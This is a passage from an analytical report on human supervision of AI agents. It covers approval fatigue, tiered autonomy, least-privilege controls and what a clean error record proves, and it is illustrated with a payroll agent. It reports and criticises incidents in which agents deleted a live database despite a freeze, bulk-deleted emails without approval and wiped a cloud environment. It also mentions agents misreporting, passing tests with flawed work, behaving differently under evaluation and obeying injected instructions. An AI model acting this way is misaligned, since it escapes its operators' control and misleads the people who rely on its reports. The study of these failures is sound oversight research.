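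Fatigue is only part of the problem. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one case, the user had told an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copied raw invoice rows into a file and then asked to send that file to the auditor. The recipient was approved and the file name looked normal, so nothing in the request itself was suspicious.

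The volunteers saw one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would lead to | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

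Fatigue probably doesn't explain the unsafe approvals, since reviewers made only twelve decisions in about 20 minutes. The people who approved more than half of the unsafe requests mostly lacked the information to refuse them, and most of the improvement came from supplying it. It is uncertain whether the arrangement in the last row helps beyond that. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

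Better information takes longer to read. If the median times were typical, reviewing 400 requests would take 1.8 hours with the short description and 3.7 hours with the best display.

In a real payroll office, far fewer than half of the requests would be unsafe. If 4 in 400 were, a clerk with the best display would, at the rates in the experiment, correctly refuse about three of the four and wrongly refuse about 56 of the other 396. Nearly every refusal would be a mistake, and a clerk who noticed this might well stop refusing. The rates would probably get worse too, because people are bad at watching for rare events.

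One solution is to ask people less often and let them set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised the same simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another relied on a model to review them. The third group wrote a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

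The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person but gave the worst protection. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, participants had approved 133 when asked.

Yan compared whole designs that differ in several ways, so it isn't clear why people who got fewer prompts approved more. Perhaps having written rules made them feel protected. Eighteen prompts are also far fewer than 400, and approving each action might work much worse with 400. But an operator can't assume that people will read requests more carefully when there are fewer of them.

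### Losing the skill to judge

Evidence on lost skill is harder to get, because the loss takes months to appear. Shaw and Nave cite a study of doctors using AI in endoscopy (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that people who repeatedly defer to an algorithm can become worse at diagnosis when they work without it. This is close to Bainbridge's worry, though using an AI assistant in endoscopy is a different job from supervising an agent.

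Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They collect research on lost skills, reduced vigilance and weaker critical thinking among people who use automation heavily. Much of this research concerns AI use in general rather than the supervision of agents. For example, one study found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but this doesn't show that they would catch fewer errors in somebody else's essay.

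A proper test would first measure how well supervisors do the underlying task unaided. Half would then supervise an agent for six months while the others kept doing the task themselves, and both groups would be tested again. The test should also measure whether they can still spot mistakes in the agent's work. That ability might last longer than the ability to do the work, just as people who gave up an instrument years ago can still hear when it is played badly.

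The payroll clerk needs to know how overtime works to judge an agent that sometimes gets it wrong. One objection is that people have lost skills to machines before without much harm. Few accountants do long division by hand, for example. But they don't need it to supervise a calculator, because calculators are almost never wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how bad supervision could make agents worse. If developers count a user's approval as success when they train a model, and tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training will favour smooth summaries over ones that expose problems. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence that it has happened.

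### How developers supervise their agents

In experiments, people work on an artificial task for half an hour. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervised software agents at work. Most used agents several times a week. The developers set limits and instructions before the work began, and also supervised while planning the work with the agent, while the agent did it, and afterwards.

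The developers rarely watched an agent as it worked. Most gave it small tasks that it finished quickly, so there was little to watch, and some had found that correcting an agent halfway didn't work. One said it was better to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

The developers put most of their effort into planning and into reviewing the finished code. The review was difficult because they hadn't written the code. One developer wanted to make a tiny change, something like a font size, and spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the code first. If the developers asked the agent to fix a fault, they felt they had to review everything again, since the agent might have changed other things.

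To cope, the developers used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done. "I don't care what it does in between," said one, who read the plan and the result.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the changes and the agent's own summary for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in a programming language that they had not known a month earlier.

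Each shortcut saves a lot of time but fails in a predictable way. An agent can depart from its plan. The studies of agents' reports showed that code can pass the visible tests and still be wrong, and that summaries often leave out what the agent didn't do. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is probably the riskiest of the four, because the developer is least likely to notice a mistake there.

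Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and some of the developers matched their effort to the stakes. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another approved every line of code for a larger system. That seems a reasonable way to divide attention, as long as nobody later puts the prototype into service.

Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents usually handled shorter tasks than they do now. Longer tasks would make watching the agent as it works more important, but also more tedious.

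### One fly instead of the group

Agents sometimes reach the right result through faulty work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks. It divides supervision into steering before the work, monitoring during it and auditing afterwards.

For one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and the agent would have passed. With a different fly, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer. The scientists found the error only because they audited how the agent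 had reached its answer.

Audits like this are slow. Passi and Singh cite an earlier test in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. At about 240 words a minute, a supervisor would need half an hour to read the exchange, and would still have to work out which messages mattered.

A more promising way to monitor agents, taken from the laboratory, is to check a few signals that show whether the work still makes sense. A fly's left and right legs alternate when it walks, so a researcher called Ryo checked that the two lines on a plot moved in opposite directions. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

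The plot couldn't reveal every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The lines still alternate and the plot looks right, but each label describes the wrong moment. The team also examined the results only after running the agents, so the case illustrates what a monitor might show a supervisor but doesn't test whether anyone would notice in time.

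The scientists steering the agent had to decide how much to tell it. When the prompt was short, the agent had to guess the method, and in one small trial it did slightly worse. A detailed prompt used more computing and required the scientists to write out much of the method themselves. A payroll clerk supervising an agent must likewise either explain every overtime rule or find out later which ones the agent guessed.

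The laboratory was unusual in that examining the agent's work was the whole point of the project. A clerk with 300 payslips to release by Friday is much less likely to find the one fly. (The interviews, the laboratory study and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also share an author, Samir Passi, so their agreement counts for less than that of three separate research groups.)

### Does adding a person improve the result?

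Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which people performed worse with a computer's help than without it. They still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their work. The study is a counterexample to the common assumption that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone.

The Wharton experiment provides newer evidence if we also consider how the chatbot would have scored alone. The last two rows are calculated from the published averages.

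| How often the chatbot is right | Chatbot alone | People alone | People with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 45.8% | 71.0% |
| Never | 0% | 45.8% | 31.5% |
| Half the time | 50% | 45.8% | about 51% |
| 90% of the time | 90% | 45.8% | about 67% |

In the experiment, the chatbot was right half the time, and people using it did about as well as the better of the two would have done alone. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time, but people consulted and followed it no more often than they did this one, they would score far below the chatbot alone. In practice they would probably learn to rely on a better chatbot more, particularly if they got feedback, and the gap would shrink. But they would then also be less likely to catch its errors.

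These are puzzles with one right answer, and the person made the final decision on all of them. A supervisor who approves or refuses an agent's actions has a narrower job and can be useful without being better at the work than the agent. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, even people with the short description refused 45% of the unsafe requests. With no supervisor and no other safeguard, all of them would have gone through.

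Whether that is worth having depends on how much harm the mistakes do. In the example of 400 requests, 4 of them unsafe, a clerk with the short description would stop about 1.8 unsafe requests and wrongly refuse 33 legitimate ones, or about 18 wrong refusals for each unsafe one stopped. Those refusals are worth accepting if the unsafe request would send every driver's bank details to a stranger, but not if it would file a letter in the wrong folder.

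Human supervision should also be compared with other checks, such as software, which is sometimes better. The monitor behind the best display traces where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it was allowed to block actions, unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, with a small loss of legitimate work. People using the display had refused 75.8% of unsafe requests, but on different cases, so that figure can't be compared directly with the monitor's detection rate. In Yan's study, however, people asked to approve each action blocked somewhat more than the automated reviewer did.

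A company could let software check whatever it can specify exactly and send only the rest to a person. That would make the 400 requests manageable, but it would leave the clerk with the cases nobody knew how to automate, which is the arrangement Bainbridge warned about. The clerk would then need more training than before.

### Keeping supervisors effective

Mitchell and colleagues list measures that developers and operators could take. Some add deliberate friction, for example by making supervisors record their own view before they see the agent's output. Others rotate people between tasks, enforce breaks, or have them regularly do the work without the agent. Operators can also plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. Mitchell and colleagues test none of these measures in their position paper, although they draw many from earlier research.

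| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| More information with each request | Tested: unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% to 32.5% with a full log, and to 24.2% with the consequences set out |
| Payment for correct answers, with immediate feedback | Tested on puzzles: people rejected 42.3% of wrong advice instead of 20.0% |
| Standing rules in place of approving each action | Tested: less overreach blocked |
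| Reminders and instructions to pay attention | Tested on drivers: 28% still crashed |
| Recording one's own view first | Earlier research on AI advice supports this kind of friction; proposed for agents |
| Rotation and enforced breaks | Proposed for agents; research on vigilance gives a reason to expect some benefit |
| Regular practice without the agent | Proposed for agents; established in aviation |
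| Planted errors | Proposed for agents |

Friction has some experimental support. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that making people think before they accept an AI's advice can reduce overreliance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users like such systems less, which gives vendors a reason not to build them. If recording an opinion takes 30 seconds, doing it for all 400 requests would also add 3.3 hours to the clerk's day, so the company would have to require it only for the few most important requests.

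Practising without the agent is common sense, and other fields have long done it. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions that airline pilots are encouraged to fly by hand occasionally to keep their skills. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or a simulator if that was impossible. The haulage company could have its clerk calculate ten payslips by hand each month before looking at the agent's versions. This would take perhaps a morning, and comparing the results would also provide an independent check on the agent.

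Rotation is harder for a small company. If only one clerk understands payroll, that clerk has nobody to rotate with, and a replacement who doesn't understand it would be fresher but less able to spot a mistake.

Some of the proposals can be justified without an experiment. The person who approves an agent's work shouldn't benefit from approving it quickly, and an employer that wants payslips checked carefully shouldn't reward clerks for how many they release per hour.

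### Planting errors

Planted errors are the most informative of the proposals because they let an operator measure how well supervision works instead of assuming that it does. Suppose the company puts 20 wrong payslips into the agent's output over several months, and the clerk catches 14 of them, or 70%, and also finds 7 real errors. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were probably about 10 real errors, and about 3 went out to drivers.

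With only twenty planted errors, though, the clerk's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 46% and 88%. The company could tell whether a supervisor was inattentive, but couldn't distinguish a good supervisor from a very good one. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because an error as obvious as a payslip for a million euros would test very little.

Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the failure rate to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting the system. The company can reduce that risk by telling the clerk after each batch which errors it planted, so that the clerk doesn't blame the agent for them. The clerk would also get quick feedback, which, together with payment, helped people reject wrong answers in the Wharton experiment. Such feedback is rare in ordinary work because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

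The company must remove any planted error that the clerk misses before the money goes out. It should also decide beforehand how it will respond to a low score. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a rotation or retraining, and warn that monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance that employers can use for other purposes. If the scores feed into the clerk's annual review, the clerk has a reason to get good at recognising planted errors, which may be a different skill from recognising the agent's own errors.

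## How much autonomy should an operator grant, and when should it be withdrawn?

A clerk with two hours a day can properly check about 60 of the payroll agent's 400 requests. The haulage company has to decide which 60 the clerk should check, which actions the agent may take alone, and which it should be unable to take. The company also has to keep revisiting these decisions, because the agent, its tools and its supervisor all change.

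### Sorting actions

How much autonomy an operator should grant for an action depends mostly on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the action.

Reversibility is easy to overestimate, because software can often undo a change without undoing its effects. In IMDA's example, an agent that schedules a meeting at the wrong time can reschedule it, but an agent that has emailed an outside party can't take the email back. Likewise, deleting a database entry that triggered a sale doesn't cancel the buyer's contract.

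Human approval is a useful safeguard only if a person can review the action, however harmful a mistake would be. If an action could do serious harm and a person can check it in time, the agent should need a person's approval before taking it. If nobody can check such an action in time, the agent shouldn't take it. For harmless actions, checking a sample afterwards is usually enough.

The haulage company might sort its payroll agent's work like this:

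| Action | Harm if wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Can a person review it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a driver about missing hours | A needless message | Mostly | Yes, but it isn't worth the time | Agent acts alone; clerk checks a sample |
| Correct a timesheet by under €50 | A small error in pay | Yes, next month | Yes, in two minutes | Clerk approves until the agent has a good record |
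| Change a driver's bank details | A month's wages go to a stranger | Often not | Yes, with one phone call | Clerk always approves |
| Release the monthly payments | Up to 300 wrong payments | Only with great difficulty | The total, yes; 300 payments at once, no | Agent has no access |

Some work doesn't need an agent. IMDA says fixed workflows suit some uses better, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies suggest considering whether a repetitive process is worth keeping. If the only overtime rule is that hours above 40 are paid at one and a half times the normal rate, a spreadsheet can calculate the pay, and nobody has to supervise an agent's judgement.

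### Dayos sorts tickets, MSD sorts agents

Dayos, a business automation company based in Singapore, replaced its IT helpdesk software with an agent that handles every internal request. Before launch, it scored each type of ticket on the same three questions and put it in one of three tiers. IMDA's framework describes the result:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
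| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Propose a solution, adjust it until the user confirms, and close the ticket without an engineer |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Failed connections between systems, updates to the chart of accounts | Read logs, diagnose the cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions, releases of new software | Nothing |

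For every action in tier 1, the agent records how it classified the ticket, its reasoning and a confidence score. A designated reviewer audits a cross-section of these records every two weeks. Dayos justifies the delay by arguing that every tier 1 action can be reversed, so errors do no lasting damage.

That seems too optimistic for two of its three examples. If an impostor persuades the agent to reset a colleague's password, the impostor can copy confidential files long before the next audit, and a second reset won't retrieve them. Asking the user to confirm the reset doesn't help, because the user is the impostor. The agent also judges how urgent and complex each ticket is, so an engineer might not see a ticket that it misjudges. The audit might catch the mistake, but up to two weeks later.

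Dayos saved $121,000 a year in software licences. The case study illustrates a sensible way of sorting, but it gives no error rate for any tier, so it doesn't show that Dayos set the boundaries between tiers correctly.

MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, assigns each agent as a whole to one of five levels of agency, based on factors such as what it can do, what data it can reach and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels go through a light review before launch. Those in the middle need an AI impact assessment, and those above them go to the company's systems architects for review and, where appropriate, testing. MSD considers monitoring insufficient for the highest levels. It is building software that checks an agent's actions against company policy as they happen, and won't enable higher levels of autonomy until the software works.

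Dayos's method can let an agent handle status questions freely while barring the same agent from security changes. MSD's method gives each agent a single level, which could hide one dangerous permission among many harmless ones, but a company with hundreds of agents can't start by scoring every action. The two methods work well together because an operator can use levels like MSD's to decide how much scrutiny an agent needs before launch, and tiers like Dayos's to decide what it may do afterwards.

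### Limits that do not depend on the agent

A tier has no effect until something enforces it. The easiest way to enforce it is to write "never change bank details" in the agent's instructions, but this works only if the agent follows them. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes two agents that did not. An entrepreneur using a coding agent from the company Replit wrote key constraints in capital letters, and on the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records. A researcher at Meta told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting her messages in bulk.

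IMDA therefore recommends controls in the surrounding software in preference to instructions. If the payroll system rejects any change to bank details that comes from the agent, it doesn't matter whether the agent has misread, forgotten or ignored the rule. The main limits of this kind come from ordinary computer security:

- **Least privilege.** The agent gets only the access it needs. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the *Singapore Consensus*, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, tie this to the current task, so that access shrinks again when the task ends.
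- **A separate identity.** The agent has its own credentials, linked to a responsible person or department. If it logs in as the clerk, nobody can tell from the records which of them changed a payslip.
- **Expiring permissions.** Access ends on a set date, or with the session, unless somebody renews it.
- **No authority greater than the authorising person's.** A clerk who may not see the directors' salaries can't obtain them by asking the agent.

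The Australian Signals Directorate uses scenarios to show what can happen without these limits. In one, a company gives an agent broad access to install security updates. Somebody outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow this, although the person asking was not allowed to delete them. The system should have checked that person's permissions as well as the agent's. In another, a company reviews a procurement agent's permissions only at launch. Much later, an attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then modifies contracts and approves payments under the agent's trusted name. The logs look normal, which delays detection.

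Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, applies most of these limits to its own payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential, valid only for that month, that specifies which employee records the agent may use, which contribution rates apply and the maximum total bank transfer. Salaries and bank details stay in a protected part of the hardware, where the agent can't see them, and the hardware blocks and logs anything the credential doesn't allow. IMDA's account contains no test results, but the design is a good model for the haulage company.

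The cap on the total transfer is particularly useful because most permissions apply to single operations. Huang argues that oversight usually fails because a user can approve every step and still get an outcome nobody would have authorised. An approval record might contain "forty-seven green lights" but no information about the combined result of the approved steps. Building on a proposal from Google DeepMind, Huang suggests that an instruction grants a licence rather than defining a task if its expected outcome can't be formally specified.

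Making this a condition for using agents would rule out most office work, because nobody can formally specify what a well-handled inbox is. But operators can often specify part of an outcome. The haulage company knows roughly what its wage bill should be, how many drivers it has and that nobody should be paid twice. It can have software enforce all three, however many steps the agent takes.

### The outage at Amazon

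Four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, they said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

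Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack (*AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*) that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default, but that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". The spokesperson called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that there had been a second AWS outage, and later told GeekWire that the other event had happened elsewhere in the company.

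The two accounts are more compatible than their tone suggests. Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's sources don't deny that the permissions were too broad. Amazon is right that a person in the same role could have done the same damage, but the public record doesn't show whether an engineer would have chosen to delete everything to fix a fault in a reporting tool.

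Amazon's distinction between access control and autonomy is harder to accept. Permissions help determine an agent's autonomy, so an agent with too much access has too much autonomy, even if the mistake was entirely human.

Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* also reports employees as saying that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require. If so, Kiro may never have exceeded the authority of the engineer's role. The rule that an agent should have no more authority than the person who authorises it therefore sets only an upper limit, which is usually much too high. An agent repairing a cost report never needs the power to delete a live system, even if the engineer using it might need that power once a year.

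Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents' access.

### Writing down what matters

Access rules can't express everything an operator cares about. For example, the secretary agent that Baum and colleagues imagine may decline meetings for the head of a research group. It has a good reason for each refusal in a given week, such as a full slot or an unfamiliar name. But most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The head regards supervising students as one of her main duties and would never have agreed to this. The agent has broken no access rule, and nobody reading the refusals one at a time would notice anything wrong.

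Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge write a "normative agenda", a document that sets out the rules, values and escalation conditions under which the agent works. It has four kinds of content, illustrated here with invented entries:

| Content | Secretary agent | Payroll agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes, and which comes first | Keep the diary workable, but put students before journalists | Correct payslips by the 25th, with accuracy before speed |
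| Boundaries on what the agent may do | Never send out unpublished manuscripts | Never change bank details |
| Considerations for cases the rules don't settle | The group's head owes her students regular supervision | A driver shouldn't lose pay because the office mislaid a form |
| Conditions for handing over to a person | A second refusal to the same student | Pay that differs from last month's by more than 20% |

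Thomas Sheridan lists five supervisory functions: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Writing the agenda covers planning and teaching, while monitoring and intervening are reduced to the handover conditions in the last row. The supervisor learns afterwards, by reading the agent's whole record, finding the pattern of refused students and revising the agenda. Baum and colleagues call this repeated cycle a spiral because each round should improve the agenda.

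They expect the first version to be incomplete. The head of the group may not realise how strongly she feels about students until she sees the agent turning them away. The considerations also have more exceptions than any list could cover. For example, declining unsolicited media requests is a sensible default, but not if the journalist is an old collaborator.

This partly conflicts with IMDA's preference for fixed controls. A consideration works only if the agent interprets it and acts on it. Access rules don't need that cooperation, and boundaries and handover conditions mostly don't either. A practical operator would turn every agenda entry that software can test into an access rule or an automatic alert, leave the rest as text, and concentrate its inspections on the entries left as text.

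Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an agenda can produce documents and inspection records that satisfy an auditor but change nothing. An agenda also takes time, and they say an organisation must treat that time as non-negotiable. They also say that if a high-risk agent can't be made to follow its agenda, or if its records are too unwieldy to check against it, the operator should postpone using the agent rather than lower the standard.

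### What a clean record proves

Bengio and colleagues want an agent's autonomy to be "earned rather than granted by default", with fewer approvals required once it has shown that it is reliable. They don't say how long a record of reliability it needs, but elementary statistics gives a minimum.

Suppose the agent makes an error in a fraction *p* of its actions, and the actions are independent of each other. The chance that *n* actions in a row contain no error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

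(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate were higher, a clean record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Actions without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors this allows in 50,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 5,000 |
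| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

An agent that prepares 300 payslips in a month without an error could still have an error rate of 1%, which would mean 500 errors in 50,000 actions. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 payslips are too few to show that, so the record isn't a strong argument for leaving the agent alone.

This bound assumes that somebody would have noticed every error. The agent's own report of success doesn't count as a check, and human checkers miss errors too. If the clerk catches 70% of errors, as in the earlier example with planted payslips, the bound after 300 apparently clean actions rises from 1% to about 1.4%. If the clerk catches only 46%, which the test with twenty planted errors couldn't rule out, the bound is about 2.2%.

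The actions must also be independent, and 300 payslips from one month often aren't. If nobody worked on a public holiday that month, the record contains no evidence about holiday pay. An agent that has misunderstood the holiday rule will probably get every payslip that includes holiday pay wrong. Twenty payslips from each of fifteen situations would be more informative than 300 ordinary ones.

An agent doesn't have to start over after an error. With one error in the record, the upper bound on its error rate is about 4.7/*n*, so it needs roughly 470 checked actions instead of 300 to reach 1%. The operator must not discard the record after each error and wait for 300 correct actions in a row, because any agent that sometimes gets things right will eventually manage that. If the payroll agent had an error rate of 1.5%, it would need about 6,000 actions on average, so it would qualify by luck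 in less than two years.

A new model, tool or task restarts the count, because the calculation assumes that the agent's future error rate will match its past one, and any of these changes can alter that rate. Thousands of correct payslips provide no evidence about how the agent will score drivers for bonuses, and a record of reading the customer database without incident doesn't show whether the agent can safely write to it. Bengio and colleagues recommend that operators verify an agent's credentials again when its underlying model changes. They also warn that an agent which keeps information between sessions can drift from its approved behaviour.

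If the vendor replaces the model every two months, an agent that handles 300 payslips a month may never build a long record. The company can partly solve this by running the new model on old timesheets with known correct results. Three years of timesheets would provide 10,800 cases without risking anyone's wages. If the agent made no errors, the bound on its error rate would fall below 0.03%, as long as the cases were varied enough. This tests arithmetic and rule-following better than conduct, because agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, as the Australian Signals Directorate warns.

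Counting error-free payslips takes too long to be useful for rare and severe harms. To be confident that the agent sends wages to a fraudster less than once in 100,000 payslips, the company would need 300,000 without such an error, which would take 83 years. The count also wouldn't measure the risk from an attacker, who would look for the one message that makes the agent fail. The company has to get its evidence from other sources, such as attacks on the system by specialists, incidents at other companies, and tests in which somebody instructs the agent to do forbidden things and confirms that the software blocks them. Removing the access is better still, because the company then doesn't need to estimate how often the agent would misuse it.

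### Widening and narrowing

When a record is good enough, the company should widen one permission at a time, so that it can tell which change caused any new problem. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, did something similar with coding agents. In October 2025, it gave them only to its own staff, for systems that weren't critical, and without connections to outside tools. During that phase, it built central logging and a process for approving connections. It is now extending access to developers in other agencies, and then to contractors.

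An agent's request for more autonomy is not a reason to grant it. Suppose the payroll agent reports that it has handled 300 corrections without a mistake and asks to stop seeking approval. If the claim is true, the records will show it and the company can act on them. Without that support, the agent's statement adds almost nothing, because agents' reports of success are weak evidence and their predictions of their own behaviour are weaker. An agent following instructions that an attacker had hidden in a timesheet could make an identical request. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that agents should never be able to modify their own privileges, and an operator that grants privileges whenever an agent asks comes close to allowing that.

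An agent's request for more autonomy can be a useful sign that a limit is obstructing legitimate work. Its admission of a problem deserves more weight than its assurance that all is well, because admissions have proved much more reliable. If an agent reports that it may have misread the overtime rules, the company should narrow its permissions before investigating.

Narrowing shouldn't depend on anyone's mood after a bad week, so the company should decide beforehand what triggers it:

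| Event | What to narrow | When to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts something outside its permissions, even if the software blocks it | The access involved | Once somebody has established why |
| The records contradict a report of success | Approval returns for that kind of task | After a new series of checked actions |
| A new model, tool or task, or a substantial change to the instructions | Whatever the change affects | After tests on old cases and a new count |
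| Errors or complaints increase | The kind of action concerned | When the rate has fallen again |
| Logs are missing or monitoring fails | Everything the company would check only afterwards | When logging works and somebody has explained the gap |
| The supervisor is absent, or misses too many planted errors | Actions that need approval wait | When a competent supervisor is available |
| An attacker may have compromised a connected tool | All access through that tool | When the security team has cleared it |
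| The law or the pay rules change | The affected calculations | After tests with the new rules |

Much of this follows official guidance. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that software automatically restrict an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly, and that operators roll back autonomy after failures. IMDA lists changes to the model, tools, business context and law as triggers for a formal review. It would allow a lighter review for small changes to the wording of instructions. That is reasonable, but the company should judge a change by its effect rather than its length, because one paragraph was enough to turn the payroll agent into a system for scoring employees.

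How often supervisors reject or modify an agent's actions is a common but ambiguous statistic. IMDA suggests tracking it because a low rate may mean that supervisors approve everything without reading it. But an excellent agent would also produce a low rate. The same figure could therefore justify either more autonomy or less, and the company needs planted errors or a second check to tell which.

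It should be easier to reduce the agent's autonomy than to extend it. The clerk should be able to suspend a permission immediately, but only the person who owns the risk should be able to restore it. Too much caution usually does less harm than too little, but not always. If the clerk suspends the agent the day before payday and nobody can calculate wages without it, 300 drivers get paid late, so the company has to keep a manual procedure that somebody can still carry out.

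### The cost of too little autonomy

An operator could avoid most of these problems by making the agent ask for approval before every action, but reviewing the requests takes time, and people stop reading them. It's possible to estimate what these approvals achieve.

Suppose 180 of the 300 monthly payslips are routine and the clerk spends two minutes approving each, or six hours in total. If the agent gets 1% of them wrong, there are 1.8 errors a month, and a clerk who catches 70% of errors would stop about 1.3. That is nearly five hours of work for each error prevented. If the typical error is €15 of overtime that the company can correct next month, the clerk's time would be better spent on unusual cases. If it is a month's wages in the wrong account, the five hours are worth spending. Because 1% is an upper bound on the error rate, the time spent per prevented error may be considerably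 higher.

An operator should compare an agent with whoever would otherwise do the work. A company that demands perfection from the agent but has never measured its clerks' error rate may be keeping the worse of the two. Clerks' errors are likely to be familiar, though, whereas an agent can repeat one misunderstanding 300 times in a morning. Operators therefore have good reason to limit how many actions an agent can take before someone checks them, even when its average error rate is lower than the clerks'.

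Excessive restriction can also weaken security, because staff find ways around it. An employee who is tired of requesting access might give the agent their own password, which would defeat the separate identity, the expiry date and the log. To reduce this kind of friction, GovTech let its developers run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agents can execute some commands without constantly asking for approval.

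The haulage company could do the same with a copy of the payroll data. The agent could recalculate every payslip any number of times, in any order and by any method, without asking the clerk. It would have no connection to the live system, and the clerk would compare its final figures with last month's before copying anything into that system.

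## What should a supervisor do when the system says all is well and they doubt it?

Even when an operator sets an agent's permissions carefully, a supervisor will eventually doubt a reassuring message. Two of the incidents Huang describes, in which agents did not follow their instructions, show why it is not enough to ask the agent again or tell it to stop.

### The database and the inbox

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, even though he had declared a freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025). The agent then told him that rolling the database back to an earlier saved version was impossible because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin found that the rollback worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

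Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The account of the rollback comes from Lemkin's own posts. If it is right, the agent correctly reported what it had done but wrongly said that it could not be undone. Agents' admissions have generally proved more reliable than their claims of success, but an admission covers only the agent's own actions, not what the platform can restore. A customer who believed the agent might have spent weeks rebuilding data that still existed.

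In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to wait for her approval before deleting any emails. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation, replacing earlier parts with a shorter version that left out her instruction.

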